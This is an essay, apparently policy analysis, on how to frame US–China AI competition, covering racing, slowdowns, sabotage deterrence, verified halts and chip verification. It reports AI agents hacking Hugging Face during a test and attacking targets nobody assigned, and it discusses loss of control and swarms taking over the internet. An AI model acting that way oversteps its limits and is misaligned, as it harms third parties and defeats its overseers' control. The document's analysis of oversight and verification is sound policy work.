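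Friendly words can also hide ambition. Brookings (2021) compared what Chinese leaders said at home and abroad about becoming a "cyber great power". The phrase was in the title of almost every major speech on telecommunications and networks that Xi had given to a domestic audience since 2014, but foreign ministry spokespeople used it only once in six years. Brookings concludes that Beijing deliberately plays down its aims to avoid alarming foreigners. Other governments do this too, but it is a reason to read Chinese essays against race talk with some care, since Beijing gains if Americans stop thinking of AI as a contest while Chinese officials still do.

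The same research shows that China's wish for technological independence predates the chip war. Years before Trump's restrictions on Huawei, Xi warned that foreign control of core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. His warning is consistent with a reaction to Snowden's disclosures.

Germany's purchases of Russian gas show that describing a relationship too mildly can do harm. For years German leaders described the Nord Stream 2 pipeline as a commercial project, while Poland and others called it a security threat. By 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia cut the flow, and Germany had to find other supplies quickly and at great expense. The people who had warned of a security threat were right, but they had been dismissed as Cold War thinkers.

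AI has real military uses. Heeks and He cite a Chinese description of AI-enabled fighting capabilities as "a focal point in major power competition". A government that refused to discuss these uses as a matter of security would be deceiving itself. Critics of security language have a much stronger case when it is applied to copyright, state consumer laws and chatbots in general than when it is applied to weapons and hacking tools.

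The other side may also exploit goodwill. A president who has staked his reputation on a friendship has a reason to overlook a broken promise, and a rival who knows this can ask for more. But a country can speak politely and still check carefully that promises are kept. The checking protects it from exploitation, and harsh language is no substitute for that.

### What a sound test would need

The effect on public opinion is fairly easy to test. A researcher would give people the same facts about Chinese and American AI and vary only the description, with one group reading about a race, another about a shared danger and a third reading neither. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment lacked the third group. The questions should include a trade-off, since people will support both leadership and safety if they don't have to choose between them. The researcher should ask again some weeks later, because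 people hear many competing messages and may soon forget one article.

The groups also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, measured in standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people, at the usual 5% threshold. A moderate effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, which Zhang and Dafoe had. A small one of 0.1 requires about 1,570, three times what they had. Small effects are worth finding here, since a frame that shifts each listener slightly can still matter when officials repeat it for years.

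The experiment should run in both countries. Zhang and Zu are studying both countries in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*. They point out that China, unlike the Soviet Union or Japan, is both a military and a commercial rival, so people may want a Chinese product for its quality but also fear it because it is Chinese. A test that varies only the threat would miss the product's appeal.

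Effects on policy are harder to establish because researchers can't randomly assign frames to parliaments. They could list every significant AI bill over several years, including those that passed easily, and compare bills whose opponents used the China argument with similar bills whose opponents didn't. Starting from famous defeats like SB 1047 would give a misleading answer. Lobbyists also choose the argument for the bills they most want to stop, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the words with the effect of lobbying money. Records of what legislators intended before they heard the argument would help a great deal.

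Testing the claim about the rival's behaviour requires a case in which the words changed and the policy did not, and such cases are rare. Iran helped the United States set up a new Afghan government in late 2001. On January 29, 2002, President George W. Bush named Iran as part of an "axis of evil". Ryan Crocker, an American diplomat who had been meeting Iranian officials about Afghanistan, later blamed the speech for wrecking that cooperation. Even this case does not isolate the effect of the words, because Israel had seized a ship carrying Iranian weapons earlier in January and American attitudes were already hardening.

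A researcher could apply the method of Tan and colleagues to AI on a finer scale, comparing the days after a hostile American speech with the days after a new restriction. The outcome would have to be an action that commits resources, such as funding a secret project or ordering that the country's chips be pooled, since angry newspaper articles are only words. The researcher would also have to name that outcome in advance, because in any given month someone in Beijing announces something that could be mistaken for a reaction.

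## Choosing policies when the description may be wrong

Governments have to choose AI policies before anyone can prove how hostile the competition is. A government that prepares for an enemy can turn a friendly competitor into one, but it can also leave its country vulnerable if it wrongly assumes the competition is friendly. It therefore needs to know how much harm each mistake would do, as well as which description is more likely.

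### The cost of each mistake

Suppose Washington is considering an agreement with Beijing to limit AI development in both countries. If Washington signs and Beijing exploits the agreement, the United States loses 100. If Washington refuses and Beijing would have kept its word, the United States loses 40, because both countries go on taking risks they could have avoided. The numbers are invented. If p is the probability that Beijing would exploit the agreement, signing has an expected cost of 100p and refusing has one of 40(1 − p). Signing is better when

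100p < 40(1 − p), which means p < 40/140,

or about 29%.

Now suppose inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss from 100 to 30. The threshold rises to 40/70, about 57%, so Washington should sign even if it thinks Beijing is slightly more likely than not to cheat. The same calculation applies to Beijing. If each government sees a 40% chance that the other will cheat, both should sign only if there are inspections. Inspections can therefore make an agreement worthwhile for adversaries even if their opinions of each other don't change.

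In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah, to check what left the gates. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of having begun testing a banned missile in 2008, and left the treaty in 2019.

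Inspections may also expose secrets. If that lowers Washington's payoff by 10 whatever Beijing does, the threshold falls from 57% to 30/70, or 43%. If it lowers the payoff by 20, the threshold returns to 29%, where it was without inspections. Good verification therefore has to reveal cheating without revealing much else.

People who disagree about AI policy often use very different numbers in this calculation, so they could want opposite policies even if they agreed completely about China. Someone who expects AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage might put the harm from wrongly trusting at 1,000, which lowers the threshold without inspections to about 4%. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in a loss of human control might increase the harm from wrongly distrusting from 40 to 400, which raises the threshold to 80%.

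### Racing to keep the lead

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the wish to reach AGI first drive a country's decisions about AI. A racing government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow a rival's developers. Anthropic has made a milder case for keeping the lead, arguing that democracies already have far more computing power than China and mainly need to avoid helping it catch up.

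The case for racing needs four things to be true: AGI is possible soon, it gives its owner a decisive advantage, it matters a great deal who that owner is, and the rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that slowing development would also slow safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study. That was a good argument in 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, safety researchers already have plenty to study and need more time to study it.

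A policy of racing also needs a plan for ending the race. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes that the United States offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning. China would accept limits on the spread of AI, and the United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven challenges for an American national project. It has to stay ahead, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any technical limits, keep control of its systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a seizure of power at home. If it had an independent 90% chance of managing each, it would have a 48% chance of managing all seven. The chances are surely not independent, but the project would still need a very high chance of managing each one. Barnett and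 Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to advanced AI development, so they have no reason to keep the list short.

This policy could persuade China to start racing to superintelligence if it isn't already. If it is, a growing American lead could provoke the attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a lead Americans regard as a safety margin may look to Beijing like "a closing window". Early signs of failure would include Chinese companies withdrawing their best models from public view and American companies shortening their safety tests. The policy could also fail less dramatically, if the United States stays ahead for years but gets no political or military benefit that would justify the risks.

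### Spending part of the lead on safety

A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work more carefully. Amodei proposes to slow the improvement of AI models without stopping it, in three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing group METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
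- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei assumes that China will keep developing AI unless someone persuades it to stop, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. As Bauschard explains, Amodei's essay therefore allows democracies to slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

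That limit is a problem for the plan. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead was about six months in mid-2026 and perhaps nine by November. The United States therefore can't gain a year or two from its lead alone.

Whether it can buy more depends on how far Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose the lead is L months and a share f of Chinese progress comes from American work, for example by distillation. For every month of progress that American companies give up, China loses f of a month, and the gap shrinks by only 1 − f. The longest delay the United States can afford is

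L / (1 − f).

With a six-month lead, that is 6 months if f is 0, 12 if f is 0.5 and 24 if f is 0.75. Much of the disagreement over whether America could slow down alone is in effect about the size of f. *America First* suggests that it might be able to, since no other country can produce a frontier model. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues from game theory that slowing down alone would not work.

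A government would also want to stop well before using up the whole lead, because in the race models competitors usually have the most reason to cut corners when they are level. It would know the policy was failing if tests such as CAISI's showed the gap closing faster than planned, or if the companies used the extra months to build more products and the safety problems were no closer to being solved.

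### The slowdown debate of September 2026

Amodei's proposal was put to a public test within days, prompted most immediately by American accidents. OpenAI's models had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It emerged only afterwards that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what was in effect a shared message board, as Zvi describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) adds that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

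In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run Anthropic's competitors, publicly agreed. A company that slows down alone loses customers, but one that slows down with everyone else may lose very little, so even bitter competitors can want a general slowdown. Agreeing in public also doesn't require them to do anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the warning about commercial racing but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept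 every company in its place would therefore benefit Anthropic.

Trump refused the next day, repeating that whoever wins AI wins. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". David Sacks told the executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. This was only partly fair, because although any company could slow down alone, Amodei had explained that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need the government's support. Coxon hoped both countries would slow down and warned that the industry would otherwise run the same race with China.

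House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and called for one big meeting of industry leaders, but he warned against losing the edge over China. The meeting took place at the White House on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the six companies that signed the resulting accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check those controls, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports.

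Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already doing some of what it asks. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump said the companies would enforce the accord by "policing each other". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

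The accord resembles the first of Amodei's steps, though an auditor who reviews controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord does not limit the speed of development, and Trump said on the same day that he would never stifle the technology. He hadn't wanted to do much with China either: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

The companies did show that they could hold back. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the meeting, and Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then called for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. The public agrees with him about the pace, at least in general terms. In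 an October poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow.

Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article, quotes several Chinese commentators who thought that both American camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Asked about the slowdown debate, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper AI governance.

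Sputnik and Global Times are Russian and Chinese state media, so the article shows what Beijing was happy for people to read. But the commentators had a point, because Amodei had called for coordination in the same essay where he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation. To Beijing, the offer was that China should slow down too, stay behind, and have fewer chips. Shultz (2026), an American critic, made a similar complaint in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accusing Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war and quoting his description of his own position on China as "hawkish".

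The commentators went too far in treating the safety argument as only a cover for chip controls. The Hugging Face incident happened, and Amodei could have asked for chip controls more directly, without calling for a slowdown of his own industry. Still, China has no clear reason to accept a proposal that combines restraint with containment. If Washington wants Chinese restraint, it will probably have to offer something in return, such as a defined change in the chip controls once inspectors confirm compliance.

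### Threatening to disable a runaway project

A harsher way to restrain a rival is to threaten its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI.

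Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state that rushes to build an AI able to dominate everyone else. If the state loses control of the system, other countries are in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate them. Those countries therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case. They could secretly corrupt the model's training, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or, at the extreme, bomb it. Since each side knows this, neither should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the threat stable by stating in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

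The attraction is that this requires no trust whatever. It assumes only that the rival is hostile, sensible and watching closely.

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack. Sabotage of an AI project has to succeed before the project gives a state a decisive advantage, because that state could then prevent retaliation. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and, if it notices, an 80% chance of disabling it. Sabotage would then stop the project 64% of the time. A government that values dominance highly enough might gamble on the other 36%.

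It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A training run aimed at dominance uses the same chips as one aimed at office software. Amodei writes that AI is already starting to build its own successors across the industry, and Beijing could call that a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that their doctrine already describes the world, yet there is no public case of either government sabotaging the other's AI projects. Perhaps neither has gone far enough to provoke sabotage, but it is at least as likely that neither government thinks about AI in this way.

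Another difficulty, according to Barnett and Scher, is that the companies' security must be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough for a rival state to see in and do damage. That range is narrow, so a company that improves its defences against criminals could accidentally keep the rival state out too.

If the competition is less hostile than the doctrine supposes, announcing plans to disable Chinese data centres would make it more hostile. The signs of failure would be data centres moving underground, projects disappearing from view, or a government blaming sabotage for an ordinary fault. Strategists who echo the doctrine worry least about the last of these, but it should concern them most because large training runs often break down, and a frightened government may act before it learns the cause.

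### Agreeing on incidents and tests

The United States and China have started on a more modest policy by planning an incident channel. Governments that make narrow agreements like this can warn each other about accidents. They can also compare methods of testing models, which may help both notice dangerous abilities sooner.

The rival needs only to prefer fewer accidents, which even a hostile state can easily do. The possible losses are also small. If wrongly trusting China to give warnings means a loss of 5, and wrongly refusing the arrangement means a loss of 10, joining is the better choice as long as the chance of exploitation is below 10/15, or 67%. Trump asked why the leader should do anything, and here the reason is that the leader has the most advanced models and so the most serious accidents to explain.

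A narrow agreement is most likely to fail through neglect. Test messages go unanswered, or one government learns of the other's accident from a newspaper. The agreement could also work as intended but cover too little. The two governments might exchange warnings for years, and cite them as evidence that they were managing the risk, while their companies built systems that neither government could control.

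### Agreeing on a verified halt

Barnett and Scher want governments to have an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let them stop the most dangerous AI development everywhere if they chose to. A halt, meaning a decision to use the switch, would last until researchers could show that it was safe to continue, which might take decades.

It would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and control chips and some kinds of research. Existing AI products could stay in use. The two countries would not have to like each other, but China would have to believe the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence is worse than staying behind the United States, and the United States would have to believe it is worse than giving up its lead.

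Barnett and Scher compare the risks of four futures:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has measured them. The rating for war seems too low, since enforcing a halt on an unwilling nuclear power could start one. They concede that a halt is hard to carry out, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

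Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it would delay medical and other benefits. But a halt could quickly become more feasible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint between countries, but argues that political will might grow dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

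The worst failure would be a secret project that continued while everyone else had stopped. A halt makes cheating more valuable because those who comply stop advancing. The signs would be unaccounted-for chips, large unexplained electricity use, or a sudden leap in ability by a developer that had supposedly stopped.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

Large training runs are hard to hide. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply to a developer. An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Finishing the run in 90 days would take

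10²⁶ / (0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes or more. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and no one needs permission to look.

Satellite images can show a large data centre, but one used to train a model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Outside observation therefore can't show whether a state has broken a promise about training.

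Counting chips would help, because few companies can make them. But smugglers have already taken an unknown number into China, possibly enough for a run of this size, so a count that began today would be incomplete at first. Inspectors would need time and access to find the missing chips before either government could rely on the total.

Chips could also report their location, using a feature that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding to the built-in software. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The obstacle is suspicion of such features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having. A system that both countries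 could examine, and that covered American data centres too, would have a better chance of being accepted than one that Washington designed alone.

Checking the training itself requires cooperation from the developer. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of the model in training. Inspectors could later rerun short stretches to check whether the developer had described the run truthfully. As far as is publicly known, no two governments have used such a system. Embedded evaluators already exist, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. They can see whether a company follows its own safety rules, which satellites can't show. But Beijing has little reason to believe evaluators invited by an American company, and Washington would be just as doubtful of Chinese ones. Evaluators can help the two countries check on each other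 only if each country accepts the other's evaluators or both accept a third party's.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends giving that job to an international body that works with the United Nations and draws on decades of arms control between countries that did not trust each other. Such a body would be more acceptable to China than a club of democracies, but it would be slow to set up, and the United States would have to let it restrict American companies.

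The activities that are hardest to check are small in scale, and they are becoming more important. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, a training run that takes 32,000 chips now would take 4,000 in two years. AI models that do research also run on ordinary chips, and their use of those chips looks like any other customer's. Given access and an honest count of chips, inspectors in 2026 could therefore police a rule against huge new training runs fairly well, but they could not reliably police a ban on AI research. The cut in losses from 100 to 30 is plausible for the rule on training runs and much too optimistic for the research ban.

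### Steps that are sound under both descriptions

The table gives the cost to Washington of adopting each policy and being wrong about China.

| Policy | If China is less hostile than assumed | If China is more hostile than assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Starts a race that China had not joined | Invites theft or attack before the lead is decisive |
| Spend part of the lead | Gains less time than the two could have agreed on | China uses the delay to catch up |
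| Threaten sabotage | Helps to turn a competitor into an enemy | A hidden project may still succeed |
| Narrow agreements | Misses the chance of a larger agreement | Some warnings never come |
| Verified halt | Delays the benefits of AI | A secret project could win outright |

Only the narrow agreements have a small cost in both columns. A few other measures are worth doing whatever the chance of exploitation, because each pays for itself in both cases:

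- Protecting models from theft keeps them from a hostile government, and from criminals if the government turns out to be friendly. Supporters of sabotage may object that strong security hides dangerous projects, so it should come with some agreed openness about large data centres.
- Outside evaluation of the most capable models reduces accidents, which hurt the country that has them whoever is ahead.
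- Disclosure rules cost developers little time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the main American safety bills require the biggest companies to publish things like the rules their models are supposed to follow.
- Developing and testing an off switch commits nobody to using it. A government that expects a race might still want one if its own project went wrong.
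- Repairing flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids makes an attack less damaging and a false alarm less likely.

Chip controls are harder to judge. They protect the American lead if China is hostile, but if it isn't, they give it one of its strongest reasons to become so. Keeping the controls while stating what China could do to have them eased would reduce that risk without giving up much of the protection.

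Small agreements can also help a government estimate the chance that its rival is exploitative. Suppose Washington puts that chance at 40% for Beijing, above the 29% threshold for an agreement without inspections. It thinks an honest Beijing would keep a certain minor promise 90% of the time and an exploitative one 50% of the time. If Beijing keeps the promise, the odds that it is exploitative fall from 0.67 to 0.67 × 50/90, or 0.37. The probability is then 27%, just below the threshold.

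Small promises are a poor test of a state that would keep them all until a large one was worth breaking. If an exploitative Beijing would keep the minor promise 90% of the time, as a cooperative one would, Washington learns nothing from seeing it kept. A promise to report escaped models even when the other side has not noticed them would be a better test, because it is tempting to break.
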